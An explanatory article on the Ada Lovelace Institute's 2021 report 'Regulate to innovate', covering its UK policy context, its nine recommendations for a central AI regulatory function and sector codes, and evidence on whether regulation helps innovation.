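# "Regulate to innovate": the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2021 report on UK AI regulation

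## Why was the report written, and how was it made?

*Regulate to innovate* is a report on how the United Kingdom should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, published it on 29 November 2021, two months after the UK government announced its ambition to make the country an "AI superpower". The government had also promised to settle its position on AI rules in early 2022 in a white paper, a document that sets out proposed policy. The institute wanted to shape that white paper and addressed nine recommendations to its drafters. The report's central claim is that clear rules help companies innovate, because companies then know what the law requires, the public has reason to trust their products, and those products can still enter foreign markets.

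The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that pays for research on education, welfare and justice, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in early 2018 and funds it. The founding partners included the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI) and techUK, the technology industry's trade association. The institute says its mission is to make data and AI "work for people and society", and that it is interested in how these technologies shift power within society. Harry Farmer was the report's lead author, and Andrew Strait and Imogen Parker made substantive contributions. The web edition of *Regulate to innovate* (2021) lists only Farmer and Parker at the top.

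Farmer and Parker thought the matter urgent because organisations around the world were already using AI to sort job applicants, decide who could claim public benefits and set loan terms. They wrote that in many of these cases nobody had yet shown that the systems could do the job fairly or accurately.

### UK policy up to November 2021

In 2021 the UK had no law specific to AI, but many older laws applied to it. Over 90 regulators enforced the law in fields such as transport, finance, telecommunications and health, and any of them might come across AI. For example, a company that trained a system on personal data answered to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, and one that sold AI as a medical product answered to the medicines regulator. As of 2016 the regulators together spent about £4 billion a year, according to Farmer and Parker. The competition authority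 and the communications regulator, Ofcom, each spent far more than the Equality and Human Rights Commission.

This arrangement was deliberate. In 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Parliament, advised against "blanket AI-specific regulation", and the government agreed, leaving each regulator to deal with AI in its own field. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, 2023) describes uneven results. The Information Commissioner's Office was among the most active regulators and produced a guide to AI audits, while the equalities regulator produced no AI guidance between 2018 and 2021. In 2020 three regulators formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum to coordinate their work, and the financial regulator joined in April 2021. Roberts and colleagues also give a constitutional reason for working sector by sector.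 Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health and education policy, while Westminster controls data protection. A single AI law for the whole country would therefore have to rest on Westminster's own powers, win the consent of the devolved governments, or break convention by overriding them.

The UK Government funded AI well before it considered new rules for it. Its *Artificial Intelligence Sector Deal*, first published on 26 April 2018, was an agreement with the AI industry. (Farmer and Parker date it to 2017, the year of the industrial strategy from which it came.) The *AI Sector Deal* describes a package of up to £0.95 billion, mostly for research, skills and access to data. It also provided for three bodies, none of them a regulator: an AI Council of outside experts, an Office for AI inside government, and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise on the ethical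 use of data.

In January 2021 the UK AI Council, which advised the government, published its *AI Roadmap*. The roadmap drew on the views of more than 100 experts besides the Council's members and made 16 recommendations. The main one was a new national strategy. Most of the roadmap concerns research and skills, but the Council also asked for "strong but flexible legislation" and for regulators with enough money and ability to give timely oversight. It suggested that an independent body should advise on the next steps. It also wanted the UK to lead the world in "responsive" regulation, meaning rules that adapt more often than usual. Farmer and Parker misquote "responsive" as "responsible", which loses the point about speed.

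Six months later, in July 2021, the UK Government published *Digital Regulation*, usually called the Plan for Digital Regulation. In the foreword, the Digital Secretary, Oliver Dowden, said he expected "a deregulatory approach overall". Policymakers were to try non-regulatory measures such as technical standards first, and to regulate only "when absolutely necessary", according to the accompanying press release, *New plan to make Britain global leader in innovation-focused digital regulation*. But the government also admitted in the plan that many digital businesses were operating without appropriate guardrails, and said that well-designed regulation can drive growth. Ministers therefore shared the general idea behind the title *Regulate to innovate*, but they treated new rules as a last resort, while the institute treated the lack of rules as the problem.

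Farmer and Parker also define "regulation" more narrowly than the UK Government, whose plan uses the word for everything from primary legislation to norms and self-regulation by companies. They reserve it for the codified, "hard" rules that governments establish, and use "governance" for softer means of influence such as norms, conventions and voluntary codes. The narrower definition matters to their argument because under it the UK had produced a good deal of governance but very little AI regulation, whereas counting ethics guides as regulation would mean that the UK had been regulating AI for years. They also distinguish *ex ante* measures, which aim to prevent harm, from *ex post* ones, which put harm right afterwards or give the victim redress.

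The UK Government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, promised the white paper. In support of the sector-by-sector approach, the strategy argued that many harms attributed to AI are older harms in a new form, that the detail of any rule has to fit a particular use, and that existing regulators can act faster than Parliament can agree on a regime for every sector. It also listed problems with this approach. Regulators might impose contradictory requirements on a company working in several sectors, or leave gaps where no regulator felt responsible, and data protection law might come to dominate a subject much wider than data. The strategy concluded that "now is the time to decide" whether the approach was still right.

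They did not decide. The UK Government left three main options open:

- removing existing rules that held back innovation without good cause;
- keeping the sector-based approach and giving regulators more room to work flexibly;
- adding principles or rules specific to AI that would apply across sectors.

The institute's recommendations came closest to the last of these. But the choice may not have been fully open. techUK (2021) reported that the minister Chris Philp expected the position to keep "regulatory intervention to a minimum", and the strategy's list of actions already described the coming white paper as "pro-innovation".

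### Pressure from abroad

Other governments were moving faster than the UK's to regulate AI, and the nearest, the EU, mattered most. On 21 April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a draft law, the *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021). It sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited (which Farmer and Parker call "moderate") and minimal. Farmer and Parker explain that the draft would ban uses that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers of high-risk systems would have to assess their own compliance and enter the systems in a public register. A use's risk level depended on its possible effect on people's fundamental rights, regardless of the technique the developer had used.

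Even after Brexit, a British firm selling AI systems to German customers would have to meet the EU's proposed standards, whatever Parliament did. According to the Library of Congress (2021), the draft would bind any provider placing an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider was located, and would also cover providers and users outside the EU if the system's output was used inside it. Farmer and Parker concluded that UK developers working to incompatible standards at home could be shut out of foreign markets, and that a country without its own plan might have to adopt one written elsewhere. They added that China had published draft rules on algorithms in August 2021 and that the White House had announced plans for an AI "bill of rights" in October.

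"Regulate to innovate" did not recommend copying the EU's draft AI regulation. The draft left much of the detail to European standards bodies, which civil-society groups often find hard to get into. Sorting AI into risk tiers is also difficult, because the same software can be used in very different ways. Code that finds a face in a picture is harmless in a phone camera but can be part of a police surveillance system, so a regulator who assesses only the code may miss the danger.

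### The workshops

Much of the report's material comes from two workshops that the institute held in April and May 2021. One was about aims, particularly what the UK should want from AI policy in the long run besides economic growth. The other was about which regulatory tools and policy changes would achieve those aims, and whether the UK's system of regulators would itself need to change. The institute had framed the discussions around the approach to regulation in the National AI Strategy, which the government did not publish until September. Farmer and Parker say the talk widened to the UK's whole relationship with AI. They combined what they heard with the institute's other work that year, which included workshops on the EU's approach to regulation and research on how public bodies account for their use of algorithms.

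The Ada Lovelace Institute lists 21 participants with their affiliations. Twelve came from universities and research institutes, including Oxford, Columbia Law School and the Alan Turing Institute. Three worked for bodies with regulatory duties (the Competition and Markets Authority, the Civil Aviation Authority and the Bank of England), and three worked for the government's digital department or the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The rest came from two think tanks and a public research funder. Three more people, the legal scholars Julia Black and Lilian Edwards and the barrister Jacob Turner, also took part and commented on the report as it developed. Nobody is listed as affiliated with an AI company or with techUK, although techUK had helped to found the institute.

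Meetings of this sort are good for finding problems. An official who supervises airlines or banks can say where existing rules fail to cover AI, and a lawyer can say whether a proposed remedy would work. Farmer and Parker also included some of the disagreements in their account, which makes it more believable than a list of agreed points.

The workshops did not measure opinion, however. The institute chose the participants, and the report gives the balance of their views in words like "most" and "several". The workshops followed the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. That helps officials speak freely, but it also hides whose interests lie behind a view. Many participants, some of them from regulators, said that regulators lacked the capacity and expertise to deal with AI. Those from regulators were well placed to know, but their employers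 also stood to gain from bigger budgets. Most participants saw little benefit in a new AI regulator that would write detailed rules. Readers cannot tell how much of that view came from independent scholars and how much from existing regulators, who might have lost responsibilities to the new body.

The absence of companies from the list is a bigger problem for a report titled "Regulate to innovate". The claim that regulation gives firms "the space to experiment and take risks" is about how firms behave, and they are best able to confirm or dispute it from experience. Farmer and Parker also note the belief behind the government's strategy, that wider use of AI would make the economy grow, but say they do not explore it.

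The Office for AI, which was to write the white paper, sent representatives to observe the workshops. Its head, Sana Khareghani, later spoke at the launch event for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulate to innovate*. Strait chaired the event, and the other speaker was Reuben Binns, who had taken part in the workshops. The officials in charge therefore heard the institute's arguments early and at first hand, though their attendance doesn't show whether they accepted any of them.

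### Four aims beside economic growth

Participants clearly agreed that the government should not build its AI policy around growth alone. Farmer and Parker drew four further aims from the discussion, all of which involve protecting human rights and values such as democracy, equality and privacy.

One aim was to make sure that people develop and use AI in line with stated values. The national strategy mentioned some, including fairness, liberty and the rule of law, but the authors thought they were too loosely defined to guide decisions. They had in mind something like medical ethics, which gives doctors a common language for arguing about hard cases without settling them. Scotland had already based its AI strategy, published in March 2021, on principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Some participants wanted citizens'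 assemblies to help choose the UK's values. The authors were wary of the usual talk of "building public trust" because it focuses on making the public more trusting, when the real question is whether the systems deserve that trust.

Another aim was to prevent particular harms, which the report sorts into three groups. Individuals and marginalised groups may suffer from systems that are biased or work less well for them. Wealth and power may shift towards a few large firms with the most data, and from workers to the employers who monitor them. AI may also damage free societies through political messages tailored to each voter, personalised prices or mass surveillance. The groups do not include large-scale catastrophe, even though two participants came from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the UK Government's strategy promised work on "catastrophic risks". This omission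 was typical of the time. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a later account of the UK's approach, says that the early regulatory debate was about bias and discrimination, and that wider alarm came only after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

Participants also suggested pointing AI at large social problems such as climate change, an ageing population and future pandemics. Focusing on a named problem lets a government coordinate research funding, tax policy, public purchasing and regulation, and helps it avoid promoting AI for its own sake. Farmer and Parker saw a weakness in this approach too, because a government can announce that AI should help with decarbonisation without saying how much risk it will accept or which uses it would rather not have at all.

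The fourth aim, to make AI regulation a national strength, had the least support. The idea was that US and Chinese firms already dominated the AI market, so the UK might do better to become known for regulating the technology well. Participants only partly agreed on what this would mean in practice or whether it was feasible, and some doubted that it was desirable.

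## What regulatory system did the report propose?

Farmer and Parker proposed a mixed system in which Parliament would set general rules on AI for every sector, a "central function" in government would maintain them, and each existing regulator would turn them into a detailed code for its own field. They based this design on what they thought made AI hard to regulate.

### Why AI is hard to regulate

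The National AI Strategy had admitted that regulators working sector by sector might contradict one another or leave gaps. Farmer and Parker expected this to get worse as AI became more general, because a system that does many jobs does not clearly belong to one sector, and regulators would keep arguing over who was responsible for it. Some harms, such as a shift of power between groups in society, can be seen only by looking across many sectors.

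It is also hard to know when to regulate. Rules strict enough for a dangerous system may be too strict for a harmless one, and a regulator often can't tell which kind it is dealing with until many people are using the system. By then the economy may depend on the system too much for the regulator to change it easily. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Farmer and Parker wanted regulators to act earlier, but they conceded in an annex that a regulator who acts before harms are visible tends to be cautious and may regulate too much.

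Companies' incentives can also work against the regulator. Many AI systems need large datasets, so developers gain by collecting data and keeping it from rivals. A council that buys data analysis from a private firm also has a reason to gather more data on its residents, and may eventually be unable to run the service without the firm. Consumers hand over data in return for free or cheaper services, and companies can then use it to set personalised prices. Because of these incentives, "Regulate to innovate" expressed doubt that voluntary norms would be enough.

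Finally, Farmer and Parker distinguished three reasons why AI systems are often opaque. Some regulators lack the staff and technical skill to examine a system, which money and recruitment can fix. Developers also withhold information, often by claiming that it is a trade secret. Facebook, for example, had recently cut off researchers at New York University who were studying political advertising on its platform. Regulators need legal powers, not more staff, to obtain such information. But some models are opaque even to the people who built them, and neither money nor legal powers will change that. Farmer and Parker suggested that such models may be unsuitable wherever a person needs an explanation they can contest. *How the machine thinks*, a 2016 article on machine learning, had drawn almost the same distinction.

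### Why statute and not case law

Judges develop much of English law by deciding individual disputes. Farmer and Parker wanted Parliament to write the general rules on AI instead, mainly because a court can act only after something has gone wrong. They quoted the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, which had told MPs that the growth of case law depends on which disputes people bring, whether they pursue them to trial and what their lawyers choose to argue.

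"Regulate to innovate" also expressed doubt that existing legal ideas would fit AI. Courts decide who is responsible by asking who acted and what caused the harm, and both questions are harder to answer when a system can change without anyone's intervention. The report quoted the barrister Jacob Turner, who pointed out that a bicycle will not redesign itself to go faster.

Later legal work has weakened this second argument. Lavy, Munden and colleagues, including Turner, wrote *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes English law for new technology, which published it in July 2026. They examined how existing law applies when AI causes harm that nobody intended, and concluded that English law can generally deal with such cases without a special regime for AI. According to the law firm Freshfields'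 summary, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), they thought it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI system did autonomously, unless that kind of act was unforeseeable.

The argument about timing still holds, because the statement concerns compensation for harm that has already happened. The statement also leaves out data protection and public authorities' use of AI. Whittaker advised the drafters and shares their confidence in the common law, but he notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that very few AI liability cases have reached the courts. The Ada Lovelace Institute, by contrast, has since found that the law in England and Wales offers "no meaningful protection" against harms from AI assistants, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds*.

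### The nine recommendations

Three of the nine recommendations concern new rules:

1. Define AI in a way that fits the chosen approach to regulation, and let Parliament scrutinise both.
2. Consider creating a central function to oversee domain-neutral statutory rules, meaning rules on AI, set in law, that apply in every sector.
3. Consider requiring regulators to write codes of practice for AI in their own sectors.

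Four concern the capacity of regulators and how they work together:

4. Consider giving regulators more money to analyse AI systems and enforce the rules.
5. Consider more funding for regulators to experiment, look ahead to future harms and involve the public.
6. Consider formal structures through which regulators can share staff and intelligence and coordinate their work.
7. Consider giving regulators new powers, including a statutory power to inspect AI systems, and commission a review of what each one needs.

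The last two concern transparency and accountability:

8. Consider how to use the UK's influence over international standards to make AI systems more transparent and easier to audit.
9. Consider how to protect and strengthen the laws that help journalists, academics, campaigners, whistleblowers and citizen auditors hold AI companies and their customers to account.

The ninth matters because in 2021 academics and civil-society groups were carrying out most of the audits that found alarming behaviour. *Gender Shades*, for example, an academic audit, found racial and gender bias in several facial-recognition systems. Outsiders can't examine a system they don't know about, so Farmer and Parker suggested that new laws might make organisations disclose when they use AI and make developers publish data on how their systems perform.

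### How the central function would work

The second and third recommendations are the core of the proposal, and the authors thought they would work best together. The process would start in Parliament, because the rules would need legislation to have the force of law. The general rules would give all regulators a consistent approach to deciding who is responsible for an automated decision, what to do about bias, and when a person must be able to step in. The government would develop them with the public, academics and civil society. They would add to existing law on matters such as data protection and human rights rather than replace it.

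The central function would keep the rules up to date by regularly reviewing them, along with the definition of AI and the criteria for stepping in. It would report to Parliament every year and lead joint work between regulators, including exercises to spot future harms.

Each regulator would apply the general rules to its own field in a code of practice, with advice from the central function. The code would cover a system's whole life. Before anyone used the system, it might undergo an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of whom it may affect and how. Once it was in use, the regulator would inspect and audit it. Regulators would report what they learned to the central function, which would also receive evidence from academics, civil society and public deliberation. If it found a gap in the law, it would recommend new legislation to Parliament.

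Farmer and Parker include a diagram of this model, but they leave some of the relationships between its parts unclear. They want statute to set out the general rules, but they also want the central function to "create" them. An Act could reconcile the two by delegating the power to make detailed rules, but they don't say so. Regulators would have to take the general rules "into account", which is weaker than having to follow them, and the central function would have a duty to advise regulators but no stated power to overrule them. The status of the codes is also unclear, because Farmer and Parker list codes of practice among the "soft" measures they call governance, but these codes are supposed to include enforcement mechanisms. If no regulator covers a use of AI, nobody would write a code for it.

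### An illustration: scoring loan applicants

In a hypothetical example, a technology firm trains a general-purpose model, a vendor builds a credit-scoring tool on top of it, and a lender buys the tool to decide who gets a personal loan. In Farmer and Parker's terms, the technology firm is the developer, the vendor is the adapter and the lender is the deployer.

Suppose the general rule, for every sector, is that people must be able to learn the main reasons for an important automated decision and contest it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises lenders, then writes a code for consumer credit. The duties might fall like this:

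| | Technology firm (developer) | Vendor (adapter) | Lender (deployer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Document the model's purpose and known weaknesses | Design the tool to give reasons for each score | Give applicants the reasons and a way to contest them |
| FCA code | Give the vendor enough information to test the model | Test the tool for bias and list the data behind a score | Repeat the tests on its own applicants and let staff overturn scores |
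| Impact assessment, before launch | Supply facts about the training data | Assess the likely effects of the design | Consult people whom the tool may affect and publish the findings |
| Audit, after launch | Show the FCA records of how it built the model | Give the FCA access to code and data | Hand over its policies and a record of its decisions |

Suppose the audit shows that the lender approves 70% of applicants from one group and 60% from another. The gap may have a fair explanation, such as a difference in existing debts. Equal approval rates wouldn't prove that the tool is fair either, because it might be lowering people's scores for something irrelevant, such as the time of day they applied. Farmer and Parker also use credit scoring to argue that an auditor can find or rule out an unfair process only by learning which factors the system took into account. They therefore wanted inspectors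 to be able to examine a company's policies and processes as well as the outcomes.

This is hard to reconcile with another idea from the workshops, where some participants suggested that regulators should concentrate on outcomes and leave the process alone because some models are so hard to explain. "Regulate to innovate" says in a note that regulators often do this already, since many feel unqualified to audit code. The report accepts the approach only where someone is clearly accountable for the AI's decisions. In the example, the lender could not escape its duty by saying that the model was too complicated. If neither the lender nor the vendor could find out the reasons for a score, the lender would have to stop using the tool for these decisions.

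The technology firm's duties would be the hardest to enforce. The FCA supervises the lender, but the firm that made the model may be outside the regulator's reach, and possibly outside the country. Farmer and Parker warned that inspection becomes much harder when a third party supplies the system. Third parties supplied a third of the AI uses that UK financial firms reported in 2024, up from 17% in 2022, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). In July 2026, the FCA published a review of AI in retail finance by its executive director Sheldon Mills, which, according to PwC, identified accountability across AI supply chains as one of the challenges.

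### Who should hold the expertise?

An audit like this needs people who understand both AI and lending. Farmer and Parker described four ways to provide them. Regulators could call on a central pool of experts and auditors when they needed help, but a regulator with no expertise of its own might not know when to call. Experts could instead rotate between regulators and report on problems that several regulators shared. Permanent experts inside each regulator would get to know its field in depth, but would have to stay in touch with their counterparts elsewhere to avoid working in isolation. The fourth option was a new regulator for AI.

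Most workshop participants doubted that a new regulator should write the detailed rules. They accepted that AI raises common questions about bias, privacy and explanation, but thought the right answers depend on where people use it. For example, a hospital and a bank may both need to explain an automated decision, but a patient and a borrower need to know different things. Some participants saw a case for a body to maintain common principles and check that regulators applied them consistently, and the central function is close to that idea.

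That is a reasonable argument against moving all the detailed work to one place, but a less convincing one against any new body, because a central function with its own staff, an annual report and a duty to advise every regulator would be a fairly substantial institution. "Regulate to innovate" does not say whether the central function should be independent of ministers. It does say that the four models can be combined, and that no shared pool should become an excuse for underfunding individual regulators. It also calls for regulators to hire people who understand ethics and human rights, as well as technical specialists.

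### Limits of the tools

Farmer and Parker acknowledge that some of these tools had been tested very little. Canada required its federal agencies to carry out impact assessments, but they had completed only two when the report was written.

"Regulate to innovate" raises similar doubts about risk tiers, which spare low-risk systems from heavy rules. Someone has to decide what counts as high risk, and a system that endangers one person may benefit another. If the law lists high-risk sectors, a developer can claim that its product belongs to a different one. A list of high-risk uses has the same weakness and needs constant updating. The report also considers general criteria that combine a forecast of harm with evidence of actual harm. These are more flexible, but regulators would need to keep reviewing each system's tier. People likely to be affected should also have a say in how the tiers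 work.

"Regulate to innovate" calls technical standards necessary but insufficient. They can make systems easier to inspect, for instance by requiring developers to record where their data came from. But international bodies agree standards by consensus, which is slow, and industry strongly influences the result. Standards also suit questions of safety and quality better than questions about democracy or equality.

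Professional certification for AI developers has a different flaw, because a duty to the client may not protect the person at risk. Doctors and lawyers owe a duty to their clients, who are usually the vulnerable party. In the credit example, the vendor's client is the lender, but the person at risk is an applicant the vendor never meets.

"Regulate to innovate" considered bans and temporary halts for the most dangerous uses. Even a tightly limited use can spread, because the supplier wants to sell more and the public body that bought the system wants to justify the cost. Some participants thought facial recognition dangerous enough to ban in some forms. Others feared that a ban would destroy British research in the field. Still others replied that a ban could cover a particular use, such as live facial recognition by the police, without covering the underlying technique. No UK regulator had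 an explicit power to impose such a ban, or an agreed method for deciding when one was justified.

### What the proposal left open

In eight of its nine recommendations, the institute asked the government only to "consider" something. The exception was the first, on the definition of AI. The executive summary drops "consider" from five of the eight, so that the government should "create" the central function and "require" the codes. A minister who read only the summary would think the institute had recommended more than it did. The softer wording may have suited a document meant to inform a white paper that officials had yet to write, but it also let the government satisfy most of the recommendations by considering the measures without adopting them.

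Funding is a bigger gap. Farmer and Parker called for a "sustained and significant" expansion of regulatory capacity but did not estimate the cost or say who would pay. Nearly all the other proposals depend on this expansion, because a regulator without enough staff can neither write a good code nor audit anyone against it, a problem that would be worst for small regulators.

Even the report's one firm recommendation leaves the main choice to the government. The report says the definition of AI should match the overall approach to regulation, but it doesn't choose an approach. It says a broad definition might suit a system of risk tiers, while a more precise one might be necessary if the same rules applied to all AI. Whittaker, in *Improving artificial intelligence governance in the UK*, observed that defining AI seems simple but could become very complex, because the definition would determine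 which industries the rules covered and how well they fitted with other countries' rules.

"Regulate to innovate" also names developers, adapters and deployers as possible targets of regulation. It doesn't settle which duties each should have or who should check compliance before launch. Developers could certify themselves, which risks turning the process into box-ticking, or pay an independent certifier, which small firms might struggle to afford.

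The institute returned to the question of duties two years later in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*. Brown (2023) pointed out there that the company dealing directly with customers may be a small business that can't fix a fault in the underlying model. He wanted regulators to make sure that such companies receive information from further up the chain and can report problems back to whoever could solve them. In the credit example, the lender would have a right to the vendor's test results, and the vendor would have a way to report a fault to the technology firm. Regulators would still have to decide case by case who was best placed to prevent a given harm.

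## Does regulation help innovation, as the report claims?

Farmer and Parker call regulation a "prerequisite, rather than an impediment" to a successful AI industry in the UK. They support this with four separate arguments, each of which depends on something else being true:

- Clear rules reduce legal risk. Without them, every company has to work out the legal and ethical consequences of its systems alone, which is easier for a large firm than a small one. This argument needs the certainty to be worth more to a firm than compliance costs.
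- Regulation gives people the confidence to use AI. For this to work, people have to know about the rules and believe that someone enforces them, and distrust has to be what is holding them back.
- Standards below the EU's would shut British firms out of export markets. That requires UK law to make a difference to whether a firm can sell in the EU.
- British life sciences and fintech (financial technology) grew under demanding rules that regulators applied flexibly. The rules must have caused some of that growth, and AI must be similar enough for the same approach to work.

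The answer also depends on what counts as innovation. Farmer and Parker complain that the government's Plan for Digital Regulation does not define the word, but they don't define it either. Economists have measured innovation by the money start-ups raise, the new products they launch or the patents they file, and a rule could increase one of these while reducing another.

### Clear rules and what they cost

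The best British evidence on legal risk comes from the FCA's regulatory sandbox, which was announced in 2015 and was the first in the world. Firms in the sandbox test a product on a limited number of customers for about six months, under restricted authorisation, while a case officer helps them understand the rules. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studied the 118 firms admitted in five groups between 2016 and 2019, comparing firms already in the sandbox with those that entered later. Firms raised about 15% more capital, or $700,000, over the two years after they entered. A comparison with similar firms that never took part gave almost the same result. The journal version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), also reported that entry raised a firm's chance of getting any funding by 50% and improved its odds of survival.

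Small and young firms gained the most. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they already understood the rules. Both findings fit the claim that legal uncertainty costs firms money and hurts small firms most.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same scheme and were less sure that it helped the firms inside it. They matched 38 sandbox firms with 38 others of the same age and industry. The sandbox firms raised money in 17% of quarters and the others in 13%, but the sandbox firms did no better after entering than before, so the FCA may have picked stronger firms. They did find a benefit for other companies. After a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry within about three quarters, and more of them raised money after a year. One possible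 reason is that competitors can copy what the regulator has accepted. For example, a crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same method.

A sample of 38 firms is too small to rule out a 15% gain, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. A bigger problem for "Regulate to innovate" is that neither study compared regulated firms with unregulated ones. All the firms were subject to the same financial law, and those in the sandbox got help with it. The studies are therefore good evidence for helping firms with demanding rules, but they can't show that the rules themselves helped innovation. Someone who wants fewer rules could cite the same results, since some sandboxes exempt firms from some of the usual requirements.

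The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a closer test of the institute's proposal because it applies in every sector. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new ones then fell by 47%. The number of new apps that became popular fell by nearly as much, so the law seems to have deterred good ideas as well as bad ones. The researchers estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps, not counting the value of the extra privacy. Of the 650 German developers they surveyed, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app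 they had already built.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the missing apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to work with newer versions of Android, and in 2018 it removed outdated apps on a large scale for the first time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared from its store on one day in late March, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law took effect, roughly continuing an earlier decline.

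This is a convincing objection to the figure for apps that disappeared, and one of Janßen and colleagues' own results supports it. In the following year, 42% of apps by EU developers left the store, but so did between 38% and 50% of apps by developers in six countries outside the EU. They thought the GDPR had affected developers worldwide, but a worldwide clear-out by Google would produce the same pattern. Google's policies are a less likely explanation for the fall in new apps, because the number of new apps also halved in Apple's store, where those policies didn't apply. The GDPR probably discouraged some developers, but it is hard to say how many without an unaffected group for comparison.

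The developers' answers also show that a new law can create uncertainty before it removes any. More than a third said they did not know enough about the GDPR's details, and one had removed several small apps partly because the law was unclear. The sector codes that Farmer and Parker proposed might shorten this period, if regulators had them ready when the law took effect and had enough staff to answer questions. The burden would also vary across the AI industry. A vendor that sells credit-scoring software to banks can spread its legal costs over large contracts, whereas someone who adapts a free model in their spare time is in much the same position as the developer of a small app.

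Even a clear rule can discourage innovation if it is expensive to follow. French companies with 50 or more employees must set up a works council to represent staff, form a health and safety committee and meet other duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. When demand grew in their export markets, those firms also innovated less in response than others did. Aghion and colleagues estimated that the rules reduce innovation across the French economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The loss was in minor improvements, and they found no reduction in radical inventions.

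Since these are labour laws, the 5.7% can't be applied to AI. But the French firms knew exactly what the law required and at what size, and some seem to have avoided growing because of it. An AI law that exempted small companies could also discourage those just below the limit from growing. Farmer and Parker recognised that costs could be a problem for small firms, and warned that applying the same rules to every AI system might take a lot of resources from new entrants.

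The effect of regulation on innovation may also depend on the type of market. In *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets*, Blind, Petersen and Riillo (2017) used a survey of German firms to study innovation efficiency, roughly how much innovation a firm gets for its effort. In very uncertain markets, regulation lowered efficiency and formal technical standards raised it. In more settled markets, the results were reversed. AI is surely an uncertain market, so these results favour the government's 2021 preference for trying standards first. However, the survey was not about AI, and uncertainty about a market is different from uncertainty about the law. Innovation efficiency also leaves out democracy and equality, the values that Farmer and Parker thought standards protect poorly.

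### Public confidence

The argument from public confidence has the least evidence. It holds only if rules make AI systems safer, people find out, and they then use AI more. None of these studies examined all three steps.

If the GDPR reassured people about their privacy, it should have made them more willing to use apps. The University of Oxford researchers noted that app downloads rose by about 16% between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018. But the number of Android users was growing by roughly 12% a year at the time, which could account for most of the increase. Janßen and colleagues expected use to fall by about 31% in the long run because there would be fewer apps to choose from, so their figure doesn't isolate the effect of trust either.

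There is better evidence that a regulator's approval reassures investors. After firms entered the FCA's sandbox, they attracted more first-time investors, and a larger share of their investors came from abroad. These investors probably knew the least about the firms. The effect on funding was strongest in the first six months. Cornelli and colleagues concluded that investors took admission as a sign of quality, because they would have reacted more slowly if they had been learning about the firms in other ways.

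An investor can look up which firms the FCA has admitted, but a member of the public who applies for a loan may not know that the lender uses AI. People also have little choice about many of the uses that worried Farmer and Parker, such as sorting job applicants and deciding benefit claims. An employer can adopt a system that applicants distrust, at least until a complaint, a court case or bad publicity makes it hard to keep. Public confidence probably has a more direct effect on products that people choose for themselves, such as a chatbot or a health app.

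Even if regulation did increase the use of AI, that might not make the economy grow. Farmer and Parker left that question aside, but they suggested in a note that wider use might mainly strengthen a few American companies, which can buy up promising start-ups. They cited Jason Furman's 2019 review of digital competition for the UK government, which counted over 400 acquisitions by the five largest technology firms in ten years. If they are right, British companies and public bodies might use far more AI while much of the profit went abroad.

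### Access to export markets

Farmer and Parker say that standards lower than the EU's would "deprive UK-based AI developers of the ability to export" to the EU and to countries that follow its model. This is too strong, because a British company can meet the EU's rules whatever UK law requires, just as a manufacturer can make a different version of a product for each market. Lower UK standards would mean only that complying with UK law wasn't enough to sell in the EU.

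A more modest version of the argument is reasonable. A firm that sells in both places would rather design its product once, and a start-up used to looser rules might face an expensive redesign when it first tried to export. Firms do sometimes apply one set of rules everywhere. Janßen and colleagues found that apps missing from the German app store had also left stores for countries outside the EU, although Google's clear-out could explain some of that.

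This argument supports keeping UK rules compatible with the EU's, so it counts against stricter or merely different rules as well as weaker ones. If Parliament wrote its own detailed AI law, exporters might have to comply with two regimes. How much this matters depends on how much British AI companies sell in Europe, and Farmer and Parker give no figure.

### Could the UK repeat its success in life sciences and fintech?

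Farmer and Parker present life sciences and fintech as proof that robust regulation helps new technology spread. Their sources are thin. For life sciences, they cite a sponsored article in a trade publication and a journal article about healthcare regulation. For fintech, they cite a magazine article from 2015, a year before the FCA's sandbox admitted its first firms.

The UK's share of worldwide funding for fintech start-ups rose from less than 15% in 2010–2014 to over 20% in 2015–2019, according to Cornelli and colleagues. But London was already a major financial centre, and a scheme that admitted about 25 firms at a time can explain only part of the rise.

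Some workshop participants thought the UK's advantage in life sciences came from interpreting high standards pragmatically, which left room for innovation, and from enforcing them rigorously. The EU had set many of the rules, so the advantage could not have come from the UK writing better ones.

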